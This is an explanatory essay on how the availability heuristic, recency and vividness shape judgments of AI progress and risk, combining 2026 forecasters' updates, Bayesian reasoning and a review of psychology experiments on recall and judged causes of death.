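# How Memorable Events Shape Judgments of AI Risk and Progress

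## Availability, recency and vividness, and how to tell a bias from a justified update

The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) named it in *Availability* and argued that it usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when a case is easy to recall for reasons other than frequency, such as being recent or frightening. Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces such cases every few months, and opinions about how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is often shift just after one. It is harder to say whether those shifts are errors, since a striking event can also be informative.

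One forecaster's change of mind shows how hard it can be to tell a bias from a justified update. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw AI systems complete programming jobs that he thought would take people months or years. For example, Anthropic's model Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, or "perhaps 26%" according to a footnote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" means software engineering).

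The demonstrations were only part of Greenblatt's case. Successive model releases had beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to put much more computing power into training that year. He also listed evidence on the other side, such as the poor judgment AI systems showed when he set them to run research projects. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought the demonstrations were weaker than they looked, because such jobs split easily into parts and their real length might be a few days or a week. Without some standard for how much Greenblatt should have updated, we can't tell from the size of his update whether he overreacted to the spectacle or learned something from it.

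### What brings a case to mind

Tversky and Kahneman's definition of availability covers both recalling instances and constructing them. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate by recalling divorced acquaintances, or judge a politician's chances by imagining ways the politician could lose the election. People forecasting AI rely heavily on construction, because nobody can recall a machine more capable than any human.

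An exemplar is a remembered case that stands for a whole class. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who must judge whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide and can think of only one similar patient, perhaps because that one was the most memorable. The clinician then judges by how closely the two resemble each other and ignores the many depressed patients who never attempted suicide. The C compiler could easily become an exemplar for "what AI can do", but it would be a poor one because a compiler is easy to check and needs few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that AI systems could handle jobs of that kind about 20 times longer than those they could handle in a more varied set of software tasks.

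Recent and vivid cases are easier to recall. The recency effect is the tendency to give the latest events more weight in a judgment than they deserve as evidence. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a driver who passes an overturned car thinks for a while that an accident is more likely. In a fast-moving field, however, the latest evidence often deserves more weight than older evidence. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February already had an estimated figure of about 12 hours, and by March she expected the year-end figure to exceed 100. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) makes clear that the 12-hour estimate was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, averaging it with results from two years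 earlier would have been a worse mistake than relying on it.

Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a piece of information is. A film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war is vivid, and Tversky and Kahneman expected many of their readers to have noticed that such a war seemed more likely after watching a film like this. But the film provides almost no evidence about the danger, because a studio might have made it whether the risk was high or low.

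People who write about availability often run together four things that can come apart:

- how many cases a person recalls;
- how easily the person recalls them (the ease of retrieval);
- how easily the person can imagine an event that has never happened;
- how moving the event is.

The first two usually rise and fall together, so psychologists needed special experiments to separate them. The last two separate more easily. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, recalls picturing burning cities when he thought about nuclear war but almost nothing when he thought about an AI catastrophe. He accepted the argument for the danger but was not afraid. Conversely, a conversation with a chatbot may unsettle someone who couldn't describe any way it could lead to harm. So when a survey finds that people worry more about AI after some event, that finding alone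 doesn't show which of the four has changed.

### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule supplies the missing standard. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Write F for "progress is fast" and D for the demonstration:

P(F | D) / P(not F | D) = P(F) / P(not F) × P(D | F) / P(D | not F)

The odds of a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An update is justified when belief changes by the amount this rule gives.

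Suppose someone gives fast progress a 20% chance. A company then publishes a demonstration that this person thinks had a 60% chance of appearing that year if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is three, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such situations, progress is fast in 20, and 12 of those produce the demonstration. Progress is slow in the other 80, and 16 of those produce it. Progress is therefore fast in 12 of the 28 situations with a demonstration, or 43%.

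A second person also starts at 20% but moves to 70% after seeing the demonstration. Odds of 7 to 3 are a little over nine times odds of 1 to 4, so this person has treated the demonstration as about nine times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. That could be right, but if the chance under fast progress is still 60%, the chance under slow progress has to be below 7%. Someone defending the 70% would have to explain why a slow-moving field would so rarely produce a demonstration like this.

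The same arithmetic makes Greenblatt's update look modest. Moving from 15% to 26% implies a ratio of about 2, and moving from 15% to 30% implies about 2.4. That ratio covers everything he had seen in the period, including the discouraging results. The LessWrong commenter's objection is one way to argue that the right ratio was lower. If the jobs were easier than they looked, AI systems far from automating research could have done them too, which raises the denominator and lowers the ratio.

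Most real disputes about a demonstration concern how likely it would have been if progress were slow. If a company makes a thousand attempts and publishes the best, an impressive result is likely even when progress is slow. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied this reasoning to a geometry result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) treated the result as ambiguous because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it spent on open problems to get that one success. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October. Wiblin's caution is no longer warranted given that evidence, but his reasoning was sound given what he knew in July.

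Someone who reads about the same demonstration in ten news stories has one piece of evidence. The last nine stories have a likelihood ratio close to one, but they make the demonstration much easier to recall.

### Why an expected demonstration should change little

A demonstration that someone fully expected is about equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, so seeing it should barely change their beliefs. If it had a 95% chance under fast progress and a 90% chance under slow progress, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a 20% belief in fast progress rises to 21%. Wiblin applied this reasoning to one of the most-watched charts in the field, from the evaluation organisation METR, which showed the length of task that AI can complete doubling about every four months. He called the trend impressive but did not count it as a reason to shorten his forecast, because he had expected it to continue.

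How much a result should change someone's mind therefore depends on what that person predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about a test on which AI scored lower than forecasters had expected. The group as a whole had little reason to change its view, but individual forecasters, who started from different beliefs, might have had more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the general rule behind this, which is that a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by the probability of each. In the worked example, the belief would rise to 43% if the demonstration appeared (a 28% chance) and fall to 11% if it didn't (a 72% chance), which averages to the original 20%. The person who jumps to 70% satisfies the rule only if they would have dropped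 to about 0.6% after a year with no demonstration. Few people seem likely to do that, since a year in which nothing happened leaves them nothing to remember. Researchers can also use the rule to test statistically, over many forecasts, whether beliefs move too much.

Carlsmith applies the rule to his own fears. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model, and at 10% if GPT-6 turned out not to be scary smart. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the danger feels faint from a distance, so they put the chance at only 20% in the scary smart case, which gives 18% overall. When the model arrives, their estimate jumps to 50%, even though they already thought such a model was likely.

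The rule also limits how much growth in worry anyone can expect. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The rule does allow some predictable movement. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8%. If a mile passes without a sign ruling the waterfall out, the risk rises to 10%, as the boater could have predicted. A person who expects advanced AI and sees a small danger in it can likewise grow steadily more worried for a while without making an error, but this would not explain a jump to 50%.

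People disagree about whether to trust an estimate made from a distance or one made up close. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once aboard, and should ignore that feeling when booking the ticket. Carlsmith grants this but still tends to side with his later self on AI, because that self has more data and has seen the technology firsthand. If he is right, some of the jumps that follow a striking event reach the right estimate, but too late. In those cases people were too calm before the event, and an observer who sees only the jump will mistake it for the error.

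### Hype, alarm and neglect

Relying on what comes to mind can distort beliefs about AI in three ways. Hype is an exaggerated view of what AI can do or how soon it will do it. Alarm is an exaggerated view of how likely or how severe some harm is. Neglect is too little concern about a danger, and it is most likely for harms that build up slowly or diffusely and offer no single striking case to remember.

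Tversky and Kahneman's account uses one mechanism to explain why people overestimate some probabilities and underestimate others. People dwell on outcomes they long for, such as winning a sweepstake, and on outcomes they dread, such as a plane crash. Dwelling on an outcome makes it easier to call to mind, so it seems more probable. When no plausible story comes to mind, people judge the event impossible or nearly so. Past experience can also limit what people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates, who found that managers on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to worry about. The same person can overestimate the benefits shown in a polished product video and the dangers suggested by a frightening chatbot transcript, while underestimating slow harms because no memorable case comes to mind.

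Availability can explain both overestimates and underestimates, so it explains a particular error only if separate evidence shows which cases people had in mind. Memorable events can also make AI look weaker than it is. According to Wiblin, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the existing trend in 2025, but the public still remembered it as a flop.

A sudden rise in a forecast does not show that the forecaster has fallen for hype. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at roughly 65% of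 the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

### What a timeline is a forecast of

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but forecasters define it differently and many now prefer narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", uses the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have been reached) from late 2029 to mid-2028.

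The choice of milestone can matter as much as the evidence. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI company would be better off firing everyone in AI research and development than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave a 26% chance to the stricter condition that firing them all would barely slow the work. His median was early 2031 for the first milestone and late 2034 for a broader one that includes manufacturing and the ability to win wars. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November 2026 that experts thought "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses human ability, might arrive as soon as the following year. That headline date is for yet another milestone, so it is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's.

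A forecaster can also learn a good deal without changing their median. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had hardly changed, but that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of ease of recall, but mostly on questions that matter little to the participants. Studies of real hazards can check people's estimates against death statistics, which don't exist for AI catastrophe. Insurance purchases and travel choices after disasters show what people do, but not whether they are biased, since someone who buys flood insurance after a flood may have learned something true about the river. Experiments with AI news, arguments and films can show whether exposure changes beliefs, though they usually measure those beliefs only minutes later. Demonstrations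 and hands-on use give people real information about AI, but a company or the user's own habits determine which examples they see. Forecasting records come closest to testing whether people update according to Bayes' rule, because they contain dated probabilities and, for short-range questions, outcomes. Repeated surveys track the wider public's views but seldom show which event changed them. News archives and policy histories can show that attention or legislation followed an event, but not what would have happened without it.

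## Laboratory experiments on ease of recall

In the best-known test of the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, leaving out words of one or two letters. All five are more common in the third position, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as first. But it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and this misled people. Of the 152, 105 judged the first position more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

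In another experiment in the same paper, participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

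### Ease or number

Both results fit the idea that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that people compare how many examples they can recall. Participants remembered about 50% more famous names than obscure ones. They may have noticed how quickly the famous names came back to them, or they may just have compared how many men and women they could remember. In the letter task, someone could list a few words that start with R, find fewer with R in third place, and compare the totals.

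In a preliminary study, Tversky and Kahneman gave people seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists and so on they could list in two minutes. The guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed, and Tversky and Kahneman treated the number listed as a measure of availability. That is reasonable as long as ease of recall and the number of items recalled rise together, but they did not try to separate the two, so these experiments can't show which one people use.

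*The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances* (Lewandowsky and Smith, 1983) showed more directly that memory drives the estimates. Students saw a list in which 57% of the names belonged to the sex with the famous names, and their average estimate was 64%. In another list with the same proportions, each obscure name appeared three times, and students were told to count it only once. They recalled 28% of the obscure names instead of 7%, and their average estimate for the famous sex fell to 56%. Repetition might have confused people about what to count, so a later experiment also showed the obscure names for longer and in flashing colours. This shifted the estimates in the same direction, but by less. However, each of these methods makes a name both easier to recall and more likely to be among the names recalled, so the experiments still left open which of the two affects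 the estimates.

The distinction matters because the heuristic is nearly uninformative if it means only that people use what they recall. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, quote the psychologist Shelley Taylor's remark that "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind". The distinction also affects how to correct the error. Supplying the missing cases should help someone who counts remembered cases, since their sample is skewed, but someone who relies on a feeling of ease could go wrong even with a fair sample, because many things can make recall feel easy or hard.

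### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked 40 students to describe 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Most people can find eight or nine such examples without much trouble but struggle to get past ten. Describing 12 assertive occasions should therefore have raised the students' ratings more than describing 6 if they relied on number, but lowered them if they relied on ease, because a really assertive person wouldn't have to search so hard.

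The ratings followed how easily participants recalled examples. The table gives the average ratings from all three of Schwarz and colleagues' experiments. The scale ran from 1 to 10 in the first experiment and from 1 to 9 in the others, with higher numbers meaning more assertive.

| Experiment | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
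| First (40 students) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Second (158 students) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Third (78 students), music could not explain the ease or difficulty | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Third, music could explain it | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The first experiment fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the second met it. People who need twelve examples might end up using weak ones, so two judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the students in the second experiment. The final examples on the longer lists were, if anything, more extreme than those on the shorter lists.

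The third experiment tested whether the feeling of ease was responsible for the effect. Students listened to meditation music while they recalled their examples. The experimenters told some students that the music helped people remember assertive moments, and told others that it helped people remember insecure ones. A student who easily found six assertive examples could attribute the ease to the music if she thought it helped with assertive memories. If she thought it helped with insecure memories, she had more reason to take the ease as a sign that she was assertive. Psychologists use the term "misattribution" for crediting a feeling to the wrong cause.

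The earlier pattern returned when the music couldn't explain the feeling, but it reversed when the music could, and students who listed more assertive examples rated themselves as more assertive. They seemed to rely on the number of examples once they distrusted the feeling. But as Schwarz and colleagues acknowledged, relying on the content of their examples can't explain why students with six assertive examples now rated themselves lower than students with six unassertive ones (3.9 against 5.1). Students may have overcorrected for the help they thought the music gave them. Each average in this experiment also comes from only nine or ten students.

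Wänke, Schwarz and Bless applied the same idea to the letter task in 1995. Participants wrote down ten words beginning with T on a sheet with pale rows of T's in the background. Those told that the sheet would help them gave lower estimates of how common such words are than those told it would get in their way. Everyone was asked for the same number of words, so the number recalled can't easily explain the difference.

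### Do people just know the frequencies?

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, doubted that people use availability in the letter task. They noted that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place than in third, but Tversky and Kahneman used five consonants that are all more common in third. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in first place would get all five wrong, but would do fairly well on a random set.

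Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed that people keep rough track of letters as they read, and that their estimates then shrink toward the middle. They called this the regressed-frequencies hypothesis. Older data on letters suggested a shrinkage of about 70%, which gives a simple formula for the share of cases in which a letter comes first:

estimated share = actual share − 0.7 × (actual share − 50%)

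They tested it in German, comparing how often letters appear in first and second place. R comes first in about 20% of the German words that have it in one of those places, and the formula predicts that people will estimate 41%. For G, the share is about 99% and the predicted estimate is 65%. The formula therefore predicts that people will overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones but rank the letters roughly correctly.

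Sedlmeier and colleagues tested what availability would predict by giving 131 students ten seconds to write words with a particular letter in first or second place. For every letter, the typical student found at least as many words with the letter first as with it second. They also timed 20 other students finding one word of each kind, and for every letter the second-place word typically took longer. By both measures, people who judge by availability should hardly ever think a letter is more common in second place.

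People often did think so, and they were usually right. In the largest of three studies, 390 students each judged one letter. The regressed frequencies scored 0.65 on a measure of fit that works like a correlation. Availability scored 0.45 when based on speed and 0.35 when based on number of words, and guessing from whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant scored 0.46. In another study, students listed words before making their estimates, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their estimates for first place rose slightly, but the order of the letters stayed the same.

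German spelling differs from English, so these studies don't directly overturn the original result. Peter White's English version, which Sedlmeier and colleagues discuss, used ten consonants. People correctly judged all five that are more common as the first letter of a word, and three of the five that are more common as the third. This looks more like imperfect knowledge than a general bias toward first letters.

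The dispute was part of a longer one. Gerd Gigerenzer had argued that many supposed biases largely disappear when people estimate frequencies instead of the probabilities of single events. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, that he had misrepresented their theory and that frequency judgments also contain large, systematic errors. An experiment they had published in 1983 shows such an error. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the typical answer was about 13. They asked another group about seven-letter words with N as the sixth letter, and the typical answer was about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has N as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as large as the first. Neither an unlucky choice of letters nor shrinkage toward the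 middle explains this error, since shrinkage would leave the two estimates in the right order.

### How much of the effect comes from felt ease

The assertiveness experiments also have rival explanations. Someone searching for a twelfth assertive act may start to remember unassertive ones, which could lower their self-rating even if the feeling of difficulty had no effect. Ease may also work indirectly, by making people more confident in the examples they find. Finally, asking people how difficult the task was, before they rate themselves, may hint at the answer the experimenter expects.

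Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies in 142 papers. Some of the studies had asked participants how easy they found the task, which made it possible to split the effect in two:

total effect = a × b + c′

Here a is how much easier the task feels when people have to find few examples instead of many, b is how closely that feeling is associated with the final judgment among people who had the same number to find, and c′ is the rest of the effect. In studies that followed the original design, a × b and c′ were both about 0.11, so felt ease accounted for about half of the effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson's overall estimate was between a third and a half.

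The remainder can't come from people relying on the number of examples, because that would shift the judgment in the opposite direction. Counter-examples or confidence could explain it, but few studies had measured either, so the meta-analysis couldn't show which explanation was right. The order of the questions made little difference.

This split is less certain than the total. People's reports of how easy something felt are imprecise, which makes felt ease look less important than it is. But people who think of themselves as very assertive may describe any task as easy, which would make felt ease look more important than it is. When Weingarten and Hutchinson made plausible adjustments for both problems together, the share due to felt ease fell.

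### Which results replicate

The letter task replicates well. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated ten psychological studies with students at 20 North American institutions and with an online sample. About 2,900 people did the letter task. The FORRT atlas, a public database of replications, lists the result as a successful replication of Tversky and Kahneman, with an effect of 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.54) in favour of first place. This leaves little doubt that people make the error, but it doesn't show why or resolve the objection about the choice of letters.

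The evidence for felt ease is much weaker. In studies close to the original design, Weingarten and Hutchinson found an average correlation of 0.25 between the number of examples requested and the judgment. They also found signs that studies with weak results had often gone unpublished. Two methods of correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.19 and 0.16. The studies had about 25 people per group, but a study needs about 58 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

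Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post that reanalysed these data, argues that the correction was far too small. When the correction was rerun with tiny samples counting as much as large ones, the results were close to the published figures. Six of the smallest samples came from one dissertation on 198 children, whom the meta-analysis had split into groups of fewer than ten. When larger samples counted for more, the corrected effect was 0.006. A new set of published tests also gave a figure close to zero. In that set, 83% of the results were statistically significant, but their pattern suggested that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would be.

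Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so large new experiments are better evidence. Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known effects on representative samples of American adults. Their assertiveness experiment, with 1,325 participants, found no significant effect (p = 0.25). Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and also found no significant effect. The test statistics correspond to correlations of roughly 0.03 and 0.05, well below the lower of the two corrected figures.

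Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies on whether ease of recall affects eyewitnesses' confidence, and again found no effect. In three of their four studies, people found the longer task harder, but this difficulty didn't change their judgments.

Replication Index concludes that no credible evidence supports the theory. That is a little too strong, since the two largest failed replications both asked about assertiveness, and most people have a settled opinion of how assertive they are. The same post cites experiments with stronger statistical evidence on less familiar questions. In one set, people who recalled a few low-priced products thought a shop was cheaper than did people who had to recall many. Ease of recall may affect judgments when people know little else, but those results need large, preregistered replications before anyone relies on them.

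### What carries over to other judgments

The safest claim to apply to AI is that people who estimate from memory tend to overstate the size of a group whose members are more memorable. This claim requires no theory about feelings. The names experiments show it for lists that people had just seen, where they had no other information to draw on. Letters differ because readers see them constantly and in their true proportions. Memorable cases should therefore distort judgment most when a person's experience is limited or selective, as most people's knowledge of AI accidents probably is.

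However, an overestimate alone is weak evidence of availability. Estimates that shrink toward the middle will be too high for rare things and too low for common ones, even if no single case stands out. The same problem arises when people estimate how many deaths different hazards cause.

Claims about felt ease should not be extended to AI without new evidence. We can't assume that people who struggle to list AI accidents will conclude that AI is safe, or that asking a worried person for twelve examples will calm them down. The evidence is even weaker when people recall one thing and judge another, as when they list good or bad things about New York and then say how far away it feels. For studies like that, one of Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrections for publication bias left an average correlation of 0.02. They also found smaller or reversed effects among people with strong attitudes or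 expertise, so the effect would be unlikely to appear among AI researchers and committed critics of AI.

An AI catastrophe would be a unique event, whereas all ten of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments concerned frequencies, or probabilities that reduce to frequencies. The researchers extended the idea to unique events only by argument and example.

Even when people judge frequencies, the wording of a problem can change whether they rely on individual cases. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O. A path ran from top to bottom through one symbol in each row. Paths with five X's and one O are more common than paths with six X's (40% against 33%), but 54 people thought the opposite, presumably because paths made only of X's are easier to trace. Another 82 people got the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw a card and five-sixths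 of the deck is marked X. This time 71 correctly rated five X's and one O as more common. Tversky and Kahneman thought these people had picked the result that best matched the stated proportion, which happened to be right, rather than calculating the answer.

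## Studies of how people judge real causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well Americans knew the death tolls of 41 causes. These ranged from botulism, which killed about two people a year in the United States, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000. The researchers expected people to overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimate "quiet killers", because dramatic deaths get more publicity and are easier to remember. Their results became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic. Later studies have confirmed that the media favour dramatic deaths, but have mostly failed to find the same bias in people's estimates.

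### The original finding

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared pairs of causes and said which killed more people. They usually got the order right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some errors were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members said strokes killed more. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

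In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many people each cause killed in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. The group with the car accident figure gave an average of 379 deaths for botulism and 25,900 for heart disease. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.)

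The claim about dramatic deaths concerns a second pattern, called the secondary bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues drew a curve through the estimates to show what students typically said about a cause of a given frequency. Homicide, tornadoes, floods, car accidents and cancer lay above the curve, while asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, strokes and heart disease lay below it. "Overestimated" meant higher than the curve, not necessarily higher than the true figure. The car accident group put homicide at 8,441 deaths, which was less than half the real figure of 18,860 but about twice what the curve predicted. Students overestimated tornado deaths in the ordinary sense too, putting them at 688 when the real figure was 90.

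The researchers then went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed about 30% more people. It never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer. The more deaths the newspaper reported from a cause, the further above the curve the students' estimates tended to be, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups.

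Warning people about the problem didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memorable and heavily publicised causes tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. These students did no better than 22 others who got no warning.

The students' age, as well as the news, could explain their estimates. Car accidents are dramatic, but they also kill many young people. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that students, being young, may hear of relatively many deaths from car accidents among people they know and few from strokes or diabetes. Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, describe earlier research in which people's estimates depended strongly on how many years of life a cause takes and how relevant it is to their own age group.

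### Testing the claim about drama

Lichtenstein and colleagues inferred the role of drama from which causes lay above and below the curve, but didn't test statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. The psychologist Thorsten Pachur did so more than four decades later, in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024). He also searched for later studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes, and found only two. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) had collected estimates from 45 people in Germany, and *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) from 85 people in Switzerland.

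Pachur compared the order of the causes instead of the numbers of deaths. He gave each cause a relative rank:

relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of causes and r is the cause's position, counting up from the rarest. The rarest cause scores 0 and the most common scores 1. Each cause gets one score for actual deaths, one for media coverage and one for people's estimates. The media score minus the actual score shows how far the media distort the cause's position, and the estimate score minus the actual score shows how far people distort it.

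Homicide in Switzerland is an example. It ranked 27th of the 41 causes, so its actual score was 26/40, or 0.65. Participants could recall more media cases for only three other causes, which gives homicide a media score of 0.925, 11 places above its actual rank. But their estimates put it level with several other causes at about 0.61, which is slightly too low.

How researchers ask the question affects people's rankings less than their raw numbers. The students who started from the electrocution figure put homicide at 3,691 deaths, less than half the other group's estimate. *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) used four equivalent ways of asking how lethal various conditions are. The order of people's answers stayed similar, but the numbers varied enormously.

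Pachur classified 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on remarks by the original researchers. Some of those remarks were about causes that students had overestimated or underestimated, which biases the test toward the original result. So he also asked 250 new people to rate how dramatic each cause was, and ran every analysis once with his classification and once with the ratings.

The Bayes factors in the table show how many times better a statistical model predicts the data when it takes drama into account. Values above 3 are at least moderate evidence that drama matters, values below one third are at least moderate evidence that it doesn't, and values in between are inconclusive.

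| Data | Media coverage, by category | Media coverage, by drama rating | People's estimates, by category | People's estimates, by drama rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 (74 people) | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 (45 people) | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 (85 people) | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The media favoured dramatic causes in all three countries, although the German evidence based on the categories is weak. People's estimates favoured them only in the original study. Across all three, the gap between dramatic and undramatic causes was 0.26 in media coverage, or about ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates, the gap was 0.03, or about one place, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09.

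Pachur found eight more sets of American estimates, without data on media coverage. None showed clear evidence of an effect on its own, so the difference between countries probably doesn't explain why the later studies disagree with the original. But adding them weakened the case that drama has no effect. The gap between the categories rose to 0.05, with an interval that only just included zero, and the effect of the drama ratings was small but distinguishable from zero. The overall Bayes factors, 0.40 and 0.67, were inconclusive. Drama may shift people's estimates a little, but much less than it shifts coverage.

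The method could also miss errors that don't change the ranking, such as people thinking tornadoes kill ten times as many people as they do but still ranking them correctly. These studies all asked about numbers of deaths, and Pachur accepts that the media may still affect how worried people are or which problems they want governments to address.

News coverage of deaths is still skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the causes of American deaths in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. According to Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025), heart disease caused 29% of deaths in that comparison but received 4.1% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of deaths. Homicide caused less than 1% of deaths but received 52% of the coverage on Fox News.

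### Acquaintances or the news

All three main studies also asked participants about deaths among people they knew. Pachur used these answers and media coverage together to predict people's estimates, controlling for the true frequencies. The Bayes factor was 120 for deaths among acquaintances, which is strong evidence that they helped predict the estimates, and 0.17 for media coverage, which is evidence that it did not. Media coverage predicted the estimates only in the 1978 data.

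Hertwig and colleagues had compared four ways in which someone might decide which of two dangers is more common:

- recall cases among family, friends and acquaintances, and choose the danger with more of them;
- choose the danger whose name comes to mind more fluently, which the researchers measured by counting mentions in the press and, in a later test, by how quickly people recognised the name;
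- rely on a roughly accurate sense of how common each danger is, with estimates that shrink toward the middle;
- judge each danger by the average for its type, such as diseases or accidents.

German participants chose between pairs of causes of death, which were cancers and infectious diseases. The researchers compared the share of people who chose each danger with the share each method predicted. The average error was 19.8 percentage points for predictions from acquaintances, 20.5 for shrunken frequencies, 26.6 for fluency, and 29.2 for averages by type. Press mentions predicted choices between cancers well, so the news may matter for some kinds of danger.

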